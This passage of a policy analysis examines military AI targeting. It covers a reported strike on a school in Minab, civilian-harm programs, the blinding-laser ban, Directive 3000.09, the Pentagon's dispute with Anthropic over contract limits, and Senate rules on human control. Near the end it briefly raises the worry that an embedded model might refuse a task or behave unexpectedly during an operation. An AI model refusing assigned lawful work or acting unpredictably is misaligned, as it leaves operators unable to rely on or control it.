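Joint Staff and command officials objected to the cuts, telling the inspector general that losing the program reduces commanders' knowledge of the battlefield, wastes munitions on the wrong targets and increases the risk of failed strikes. This is the reverse of the usual complaint that restraint weakens the armed forces. The officials also warned about local resistance, which fits the Afghan findings on civilian deaths. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* gives a contrary view from David Deptula, a retired Air Force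 general. He doubts that a targeting system designed for counterinsurgency would be much use against an opponent like China, where the pace and scale would be far greater.

Nobody has measured either effect. In 2024 Congress's auditors found that some officials did not know what would count as improvement. The auditors recommended performance goals, but the Pentagon disagreed. The officials' argument is strongest for fixed targets, where studying the civilian surroundings takes time during planning rather than combat. Deptula's argument is strongest for moving targets, such as ships and mobile launchers, when a commander has minutes to decide.

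### The strike on the school

The school stood on a site that had been part of an Iranian naval facility. An American Tomahawk missile hit it within the first day of the war. In a letter released by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), 25 senators cited a reported toll of at least 175 people, about 120 of them children. The Intercept put it at more than 150, most of them children. Outsiders cannot resolve the difference without the Pentagon's findings. By the senators' figures, the strike would be the American military's worst incident of civilian casualties since 1991, when bombs killed some 400 people in a Baghdad shelter.

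Press accounts of the investigation, which the senators summarized, describe an error in the target data. As early as 2019, an analyst noted that the site seemed to have changed from a naval facility into a school, but entered this in an intelligence tool not connected to the main database that planners use to develop targets. Staff reviewed the site several times in later years without updating that database. Reports in July added that the system had warned that the intelligence was old, and that people had ignored the warnings for "expediency." These accounts are based on leaks from an unpublished inquiry, so they could be incomplete or wrong.

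Most of these failures began before Hegseth took office. Analysts had chances to correct the record both while the civilian harm program was growing and after the cuts. The program's supporters argue that red teams and specialists in the civilian environment would have made reliance on old data less likely. That is plausible, but they cannot show that the teams would have reviewed this site.

The cuts more clearly weakened the response. In May, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand asked Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, about public reports of nearly 40 strikes on hospitals and schools in Iran. Cooper said his command had not looked into them, although Pentagon policy required it to. Five days later he told a House committee that his team had spent the weekend on the reports, and that only the Minab strike matched an American one. Cooper also said he knew of one active investigation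 of civilian casualties from 13,629 munitions, while Airwars had recorded hundreds of incidents. The low number of investigations is weak evidence of how often American weapons killed civilians, because the command had hardly begun to check. Officials told The Intercept that the Pentagon also kept the protection center out of the Minab inquiry.

The military opened an independent investigation in March. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cites a CNN report that a related intelligence review was delayed. The investigator submitted findings in April, but senior officials kept them under review. On 13 July the senators gave Hegseth and Cooper a week to provide the full report to Congress, an unclassified version for the public, a plan to prevent a recurrence, and a briefing.

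Despite the demands, Hegseth's advisers told staff in October that the report would not be released until after the 3 November elections at the earliest, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), which cites Bloomberg and says the report had been nearly finished for months. On 2 November, Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026) were still urging legislators, in *Questions for Congress*, to question officials about AI in targeting and the protections against civilian harm.

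### What is known about AI's part

Cooper confirmed that American forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools" in the Iran campaign. The strike happened while Maven was helping them process targets ten times faster, but as of July nobody had publicly attributed it to an AI error. In March, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) quoted a Ukrainian drone developer who thought the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. As an outside expert, the developer could only infer the software's role from the result.

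The leaked details fit several accounts. Software may have drawn the school from the old database and ranked it for attack, repeating a human error faster than staff could catch it. Maven, or a tool connected to it, may instead have displayed the warnings about old intelligence, in which case the software worked and people overruled it. Planners may also have taken the site from an existing list without AI, as they would have done 20 years ago.

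Speed could have mattered even if no algorithm chose the target. Someone who skips a warning for expediency is short of time, and a system that can process 1,000 targets a day creates pressure to strike them all. But this explains later strikes better than a strike on a fixed site on the first day of a planned war. The senators pointed out that the administration had spent weeks preparing, so the deadline came from the commanders' plan rather than the enemy.

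The Pentagon could largely settle the question by publishing records of when the site entered the target list, whether a person or a program proposed it, which warnings appeared and on whose screen, and how long each reviewer had the file open. If planners used Maven, it should have logged much of this. Staff working from paper folders and spreadsheets would probably have left less complete records.

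### The case that AI improved targeting

Defenders of AI in targeting can point to mistakes people have made without it. In Kabul, operators watched an aid worker's car for about eight hours and still mistook water for explosives. The long observation did not help because they had already decided what they were seeing. An independent program that estimated the chance of a mistake might have made someone hesitate.

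There is better evidence for the gain in efficiency. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported in 2024 that an Army corps using Maven in exercises had matched the output of the most efficient American targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. Commanders could use the staff this frees up to check each target more carefully or to attack more targets. In Iran the volume of strikes clearly rose, but the Pentagon has published no comparable evidence about the quality of target review.

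The same tools can help protect civilians. The protection center used Maven to give commands a fuller picture of where civilians were, which a defense official described to The Intercept as a "better layer of protection." It also built an AI assistant that reportedly cut the time for civilian assessments by 97 percent in an Army exercise, though the account gives no accuracy rate. Just Security has argued that AI able to strengthen civilian protection remains underfunded.

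In early tests, Maven identified tanks correctly 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and its accuracy fell to 30 percent in snow. Image recognition has improved a great deal since, so those results are a poor guide to the current system's accuracy. In a review of Manson's book, Inside Story observed that software can erode the skills of people who rely on its output, even where its benefits are clear, as in reading medical scans.

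Greater accuracy per strike does not guarantee fewer deaths. Suppose staff once attacked 100 targets a day and got 2 percent wrong, or two targets. If software halves the error rate but raises the number of targets to 1,000 a day, there are 10 mistakes a day. To keep mistakes at two, the error rate would have to fall to 0.2 percent. The comparison favors AI more if the extra strikes shorten the war, or if commanders would have attacked the same targets anyway over a longer period.

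Software should be good at preventing the kind of failure reported at Minab. A program can compare recent satellite images with old ones, detect that a playground has appeared in a military compound, and search every analyst's notes for conflicts with the target record. An analyst had already noticed the change in 2019, but nobody copied that observation from one database to another. On this evidence, better use of software might have saved the school if somebody had acted on the result.

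### Whether Minab will produce a lasting rule

The Minab strike has much in common with earlier scandals. Most of the victims were children, responsibility is not seriously disputed, and critics also object to the delay in publishing the findings. It is not unusual that no new law has passed after nine months. The Kabul strike led to a Pentagon plan in 12 months and a statute in 16, and Congress took 20 months to legislate after Abu Ghraib.

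The politics are less favorable than in 2022. All 25 senators who signed the July letter were Democrats, and the Pentagon's fiscal 2027 budget request appears to include no dedicated money for civilian harm work. Allam and Rose (2026) reported in *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* that the United States sent no delegation to a September meeting on protecting civilians, held by a multinational group it had helped to found. Democrats' midterm victory changes this somewhat, because their committee chairs can subpoena the Minab report from January.

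Congress is closer to passing a rule on military AI than one on civilian harm. By mid-October, the annual defense bill had passed the House but only a committee in the Senate (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*), and both versions contain AI provisions. Those in the Senate version emphasize human judgment over the use of force (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). Senators proposed much of this in May and June, after Minab but also after the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic over limits on its models. The strike may therefore lead Congress to pass rules that address other concerns, as Romano found with the financial legislation of 2002.

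If the leaks are accurate, people did use their judgment in the Minab strike, but they had bad information and went ahead despite a warning, so requiring a human to approve each strike would not have prevented it. The table compares the reported failures with rules that would address them.

| Reported failure | Rule that would address it | Would a rule requiring human judgment reach it? |
|---|---|---|
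| Analyst's note never reached the target database | Link the two, and suspend the target until someone resolves the conflict | No |
| Later reviews left the old record in place | Expiry date on every target record | No |
| Staff ignored warnings about old intelligence | Named officer must record a reason for overriding one | Partly, if it also covers training and records |
| Pentagon withheld the findings | Deadline for an unclassified summary | No |

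An expiry date would only slightly reduce the military's ability to strike fixed sites. If an analyst needed half an hour to compare each of 1,000 targets with a recent image, the work would take 500 hours, or about a week for a dozen analysts. The planners of the Iran war had several weeks. Clouds, deception and a shortage of satellites would make some checks harder. An emergency exception could cover troops under attack. Applying the same rule to mobile launchers would reduce capability more, because a launcher can move before the check is finished.

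Officers who have watched colleagues lose careers over Minab might also become too cautious and refuse every target near a school, and an enemy who noticed would put weapons near schools. Requiring commanders to give a written reason for an override, rather than banning overrides, would leave the decision with them and let investigators judge later whether it was reasonable.

Even if AI did not cause the strike, automatic logs, realistic testing and training in how to question a system's output would help in the next case, whichever system is involved. The greater danger is a broad restriction on AI in targeting, passed in the belief that an algorithm chose the school, which could remove tools that detect outdated records without correcting the records. Just Security found that none of the Senate's AI bills systematically required an assessment of civilian harm before a system goes into use,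 or dealt with the investigation of harm afterwards. The Pentagon hired its civilian harm staff to do both tasks. A new statute that assigns them again without setting a minimum staff and budget could be made ineffective in the same way as the last one.

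## The record of rules written before a crisis

The Senate's proposals on military AI came after the Minab strike, but most address harms that no AI system has yet been shown to have caused, so they are closer to rules written before a crisis than to rules written after one. Governments have written few rules about weapons or spying in advance. The best known is a 1995 treaty on blinding lasers. Others are a 2012 Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons and the 2024 framework on AI in national security, which lasted less than 20 months. AI companies also write limits into their contracts.

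### Why the ban on blinding lasers held

In the 1980s armies were already using lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, and several were developing lasers that could permanently blind soldiers from far away. Sweden and Switzerland suggested a ban in 1986. From 1989 the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, brought together eye doctors, lawyers and weapons specialists to study the danger. By 1995 a Chinese state company was advertising a portable laser designed to injure eyes. A conference in Vienna adopted a protocol against such weapons on 13 October 1995, before any army had used them widely.

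The Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons prohibits states from using or transferring laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, but not from building or storing them. It protects the naked eye and eyes behind ordinary glasses, but not a soldier looking through binoculars, which concentrate the beam. Armies may still use lasers to measure distances, guide bombs and attack the optics of an enemy tank, even if this accidentally blinds someone, as long as they take feasible precautions.

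The Pentagon had opposed a ban partly because it feared that troops using ordinary lasers would be accused of war crimes, but it dropped its opposition because of the narrow wording. In September 1995 Defense Secretary William Perry renounced lasers designed to blind, and the next month the Pentagon canceled a rifle-mounted laser for attacking optics. More than 100 states have since joined the protocol, including Russia and China in the 1990s and the United States in 2009. No army is known to have used blinding lasers on a large scale.

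Part of the explanation is that armies gave up little. A rifle stops an attacker more reliably and costs less, and a country that blinded enemy soldiers could expect the same in return. The ban also allowed other useful lasers. American troops in Iraq, for example, used bright green lasers to warn drivers who approached checkpoints too fast and whom they might otherwise have shot.

An older advance rule fared much worse. In 1899 delegates at The Hague banned projectiles whose "sole object" was to spread asphyxiating gas. In April 1915 German troops released chlorine from thousands of cylinders near Ypres, in Belgium, and German officials could point out that they had fired no projectiles. The argument was weak, because another Hague rule prohibited poison, but it shows the danger of limiting a ban to a particular device. The 1995 ban on blinding lasers avoids this gap and the one left by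 the words "sole object". It covers a laser even if blinding is only "one of" its combat functions, and it defines the forbidden result as well as the weapon.

The military value of the weapons, as well as the wording of the rules, probably explains why the ban on poison gas failed in 1915 and the ban on blinding lasers has held. The German army faced a stalemate that gas might have broken, while no army since 1995 has expected blinding lasers to win a battle. The laser ban is therefore good evidence that states can agree on a precise rule before a weapon spreads, but it is only weak evidence that they would obey a rule that made them give up a major military advantage.

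### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, in November 2012. Human Rights Watch had published a call to ban such weapons two days earlier, but a Pentagon working group had been drafting the directive for well over a year. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator.

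If the Navy wants a drone that searches an area of sea for enemy radars and attacks any it recognizes, two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the project before formal development begins. They check that the design lets commanders exercise judgment, that testing will be realistic, and that lawyers have reviewed the project. They or their counterparts must approve it again before the Navy fields the drone.

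If the drone instead asks an operator to confirm each target, the directive classifies it as semi-autonomous and the Navy can skip the senior review. Human-supervised systems that defend a ship or base against incoming missiles are also exempt from that review. When there is an urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review, but not the legal one. Nobody outside the department checks how officials use this emergency exception.

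The directive's central standard is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." Liang notes that the phrase has lacked a clear definition. The American government has defended its flexibility, arguing that the right amount of judgment differs between weapons and settings, and that people can exercise it in deciding when and where to use a weapon as well as in approving each shot. This argument is reasonable up to a point, but the directive sets no limit on time or area. An officer who sends the radar-hunting drone over a patch of open sea for 20 minutes has a good idea of what it might hit, but she has much less idea if she sends it over a port for 12 hours. She could claim to have exercised an appropriate level of judgment in both cases.

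The 2023 revision of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons kept the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." Pentagon policy called for revisiting directives after ten years, so the revision came on schedule and not in response to an accident. It added a working group to help the services through the review process, tied the directive to the department's ethical principles for AI, and widened the exemption for defensive systems to cover the protection of unmanned vehicles.

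Officials have never published a list of the weapons that went through the senior review, and no refusal is publicly known. There is also no good evidence that the review delayed any weapon. In 2023 the Pentagon began Replicator, a program to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. It fell short, but press accounts blamed cost, production and software. The most plausible loss is that some engineers and officers may never have proposed an autonomous weapon because they believed the directive banned them. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the directive, and the officials who revised it have all had to explain that it does not. This would be over-compliance of the same kind as before 2001, though nobody has counted such cases.

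The directive also leaves out the use of AI that has caused the most concern so far. It governs weapons, so its senior review does not cover the Maven Smart System. Collingridge's dilemma predicts this sort of gap. In 2012 the drafters were thinking about a robot that fires by itself, but by 2026 the more pressing problem was a person hurriedly approving a machine's list of targets.

Congress has since given the directive some legal support. The defense authorization act for fiscal 2024 requires the Pentagon to tell the armed services committees when it changes the policy, and the act for fiscal 2025 requires regular reports through 2029 on the autonomous weapons that officials approve. These requirements make it harder to repeal the directive quietly, but a defense secretary can still rewrite it without Congress's approval. The directive has still outlasted the 2024 framework. Officials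 probably find it easier to accept because it mostly sets out how to get a weapon approved, while the framework prohibited certain uses outright.

### Limits set by contract

Companies can also use their terms of sale to write rules before a crisis, but their record is uneven. In 2018, after thousands of employees protested Google's work on Project Maven, the company let the contract end and promised not to build weapons. It dropped that promise in February 2025. OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when the company removed the words. The government did not force either change.

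The Pentagon began using Anthropic's Claude models in connection with military operations in 2024, according to a court order quoted in the Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic loosened its usual terms for national security customers but still barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons.

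In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarizes the court's later opinion, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company until 27 February to accept an "all lawful uses" term. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

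The Pentagon mainly argued that a vendor should not set military policy, because elected leaders and the officers under them answer for how the country fights, and Congress and the courts decide what is lawful. Hegseth reportedly compared Anthropic to an aircraft maker, which does not decide how the Air Force uses its planes. Officials also said they did not want to do either thing Anthropic prohibited, since mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal and department policy already covered autonomous weapons. On this view, the prohibitions only gave a company the power to object in the middle of an operation.

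Amodei answered that the models were not yet reliable enough to choose and attack targets without a person. He also argued that existing law permitted more surveillance than the Pentagon implied, and the weak rules on purchased data support his claim. He said that, to the company's knowledge, the two exclusions had not obstructed the military's use of Claude. If he was right, the military lost almost no capability to them at the time, although they might have mattered later.

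The Pentagon and Anthropic also disagreed about emergencies. According to press reports, a Pentagon official asked whether the military could use Claude against a nuclear missile heading for the United States, and came away believing that the military would have to call the company first. Anthropic called this account false and said it had agreed to allow missile defense. Whichever account is correct, a contract that excludes a category of weapons needs to state in writing whether it allows such a use, because there will be no time to negotiate during an attack.

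### The supply-chain-risk label

It is ordinary for a customer to refuse to buy from a company whose terms are unacceptable, but the government went further. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that President Trump and Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and banned defense contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military.

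The label is meant for suppliers that could expose the government to spying or sabotage. Hegseth made the formal determination on 3 March, and three days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's record of the case, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic argued that if Claude was dangerous, it made little sense to require the company to keep supplying it for up to six months. The government could reply that removing software safely takes time.

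Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had used two procurement statutes, and the courts reached opposite conclusions. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the designation was unlawful and that the government had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights. She called the government's record "slim" and noted that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with the company after labeling it, which did not fit "a genuine fear that Anthropic is a saboteur" (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*).

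The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, heard the challenge under the other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In April it declined to suspend the label, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against court interference with military technology during a war. At the argument in May, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao stressed that AI models are unpredictable. Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box," according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. On 25 September, Katsas and Rao upheld the label, finding that the department "had ample support" for treating continued use of Claude as a risk under the statute. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

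On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without evidence of hostility or bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). It also argued that Hegseth had skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The case was still open in November.

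The majority's strongest argument is its narrowest, that an army has a real problem if a model built into its systems may refuse a task or behave unexpectedly. But every company's model may do this, so unpredictability alone does not explain why the Pentagon labeled only one. Lin's ruling is strongest on this point because it rests on evidence that officials were punishing a critic.

CCIA, a group that represents technology firms, argued in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what can count as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain. Former service secretaries, retired senior officers, and employees of OpenAI and Google acting in their personal capacities filed briefs supporting Anthropic. If the ruling stands, a company thinking of limiting military use must consider that it could lose its other federal customers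 as well as the contract.

### OpenAI's terms and the case for statute

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work as the dispute with Anthropic came to a head. The agreement allows use for "all lawful purposes", with listed limits. According to excerpts OpenAI published, the Pentagon may not use its models to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. In early March, after criticism, the company added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through purchased personal data.

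The surveillance clause came close to what Anthropic had wanted. The weapons clause is much weaker because it depends on Directive 3000.09, which requires appropriate human judgment rather than human control. OpenAI said the contract fixes the policies as they stood at signing, so a later rewrite of the directive would not loosen the terms. But the clause still prohibits little if the directive itself is permissive.

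OpenAI relied more on how it would supply the models. They run only in the cloud, not on weapons, and the company operates its own safety filters there. Cleared employees can also help oversee the work. Unlike a written promise, a technical barrier works without anyone having to discover a violation. But software in the cloud can still prepare a list of targets for a weapon elsewhere.

Contractual limits of this kind are a poor substitute for a statute, even when the company is sincere about them. A contract binds only one supplier, and the Pentagon can turn to another. By June it was using a version of Grok in its targeting work. The full text of a contract is usually secret, so neither Congress nor the public can tell when the parties change it. The company often cannot see what a customer does on a classified network. Its main remedy is to stop supplying the product, which is so drastic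 that the company will seldom do it over a minor breach. The people the terms protect have no right to enforce them.

A developer knows its model's weaknesses better than Congress does and can write a limit in weeks. Anthropic's exclusions also forced a public argument about AI and purchased data that years of ordinary hearings had not produced. But critics of vendor control at the Pentagon are right that a company's judgment about how to conduct war and surveillance lacks democratic authority. Amodei himself has said that Congress should set such limits in the long run, and the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged legislators in October to do so in the annual defense bill.

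### The Senate committee's text for fiscal 2027

In the defense act for fiscal 2026, Congress had already told the Pentagon to create a committee of senior officials to form policy on advanced AI and to develop a standard way of assessing the models it uses, according to the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee went further and wrote its own requirements into the fiscal 2027 bill.

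Most of the text came from Democrats. Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona introduced the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026) on 4 June, and Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons introduced a broader bill four days later. The committee's Republican majority accepted the Reed-Coons language and large parts of Kelly's into its draft. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes Kelly's aim as keeping lethal force under human authority as the military relies more on AI.

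According to Liang, the draft would require the department to ensure that personnel exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment." The directive uses the same phrase, but the draft makes it somewhat more specific. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and shut it off, and take manual control through a fail-safe. The system would have to give them enough data to monitor it, and it would also have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets.

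The record-keeping rule may be the most useful of these, because investigators of a strike like the one at Minab could consult the log. The log would help only if the rule covered programs that recommend targets as well as weapons that fire by themselves, and if someone outside the chain of command could read it.

The shutoff requirement is hard to apply to a drone whose radio link the enemy has jammed, because the drone cannot receive an order to stop. Fighting without a link is one of the main reasons for making a drone autonomous. The rule's effect would depend largely on how the Pentagon interpreted it. Engineers could meet it with a built-in limit, such as having the drone abandon its mission after 20 minutes without contact. If officials insisted on a live link at all times, drones could no longer fight without one.

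The draft would also write the directive's review process into law and set criteria for testing. The Pentagon's independent testing office would have to confirm that systems work as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts. But the administration's budget request would cut that office by two thirds. Without a protected budget, the testing requirement could fail as the law on the civilian harm center did.

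A new repository would collect system failures, unintended behavior and near misses. Since the 1970s, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes confidentially to a system run by NASA, with some protection from penalties, so investigators learn about hazards before anyone dies. The repository could likewise reveal problems that otherwise come out in a scandal. But officers would have to trust that a report would not end their careers, and FBI staff's experience with audits suggests that this trust is not automatic.

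One provision of the draft would prohibit, without exception, the use of AI or autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon." Members of both parties had proposed such a ban in 2023, and in November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China agreed that people should keep control of that decision. The ban resembles the one on blinding lasers, since it prohibits one act that hardly any commander wants to hand to a machine. It does not cover the use of AI to select nuclear targets, which a separate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would prohibit, or software that warns a president of an attack, even though a false warning could lead a person to order a launch.

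The committee's draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies and would create a new command for robotic and autonomous systems. It is less specific about domestic surveillance than the other Democratic proposals, so it leaves most of Anthropic's first exclusion to existing law.

### The House bill and the state of negotiations

The House bill also contains AI provisions, but *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) found that the House favored industry and innovation more consistently, while the Senate was at times more rigid and added more reporting requirements and restrictions. House Republicans may therefore resist a framework that Senate Democrats largely wrote, even though Senate Republicans accepted it.

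The Senate committee approved its bill by 18 to 9 (Breaking Defense, 2026). On 14 July the full Senate voted 50 to 46 to take it up, but the motion needed 60 votes (LegiScan, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). The House passed its own version that month by 216 to 212, largely along party lines (Williams, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*, 2026).

Negotiators then worked on a common text without a Senate floor debate. On 3 December the Senate majority leader, John Thune, took a procedural step toward combining the defense bill with a stopgap spending measure, which Congress needs by 11 December to avoid a government shutdown. Rosenberg and Rainey (2026) report in *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* that Thune thought the defense bill could pass if it were attached to other legislation. The larger dispute was over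 money for the Iran war. The negotiators had not yet released the text, so it was still unknown whether the AI framework had survived. If the package fails, the task passes in January to a Congress with Democratic majorities.

### Scoring the rules

The table scores each rule from 0 to 2 on five qualities. Clarity is whether an officer can tell beforehand what the rule forbids, and enforcement is whether somebody can detect a breach and act on it. Room for emergencies is whether officials can respond to an emergency without abandoning the rule. The other two qualities are how easily the people who wrote the rule can correct it and how well it withstands an administration that dislikes it. The scores are judgments, and adding them up would wrongly imply that the five qualities matter equally.

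| Rule | Clarity | Enforcement | Room for emergencies | Ease of revision | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser ban, 1995 | 2: defines weapon and injury | 1: no inspectors | 2: other weapons remain available | 0: needs many states | 2: a year's notice to leave, longer in war |
| Directive 3000.09 | 1: clear process, vague standard | 1: internal review, reports to Congress | 2: waiver | 2: secretary can rewrite it | 1: in force, but easy to revoke |
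| 2024 AI framework | 1: listed bans, some with loopholes | 0: no outside review | 2: waivers | 2: president's staff could update it | 0: presumably revoked in June 2026 |
| Anthropic's exclusions | 1: short, with undefined edges | 1: can stop supplying | 1: missile defense disputed | 1: both sides must agree | 0: led to the label |
| OpenAI's terms | 1: weapons clause depends on the directive | 1: technical controls | 2: few uses barred | 2: changed within days | 1: little tested |
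| Senate framework (proposed) | 1: defines some controls | 1: logs and testing, if funded | 1: depends on keeping the waiver | 1: Congress must act | 2: statute |
| Nuclear launch ban (proposed) | 2: names one decision | 1: launch systems are secret | 2: a president can still act | 1: Congress must act | 2: statute |

Rules that are easy to revise tend not to last. The annual defense bill could partly solve this problem. Congress could put the basic duty in statute and amend the details through the bill each year, without having to build a new coalition each time.

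The laser ban could be precise because human eyes will not change, but a precise description of an autonomous weapon written in 2012 would probably be out of date by now. The directive's vague standard has aged better, but it tells officers little. The Senate draft is a sensible compromise. It specifies what operators must be able to do, such as stop the system and read its records, and those abilities do not depend on how a particular model works. It could also require each weapon's approval to state the longest time and largest area over which the weapon may search for targets. Officials could then set generous limits for the open sea and strict ones for a city, and an investigator could check whether a commander had exceeded them.
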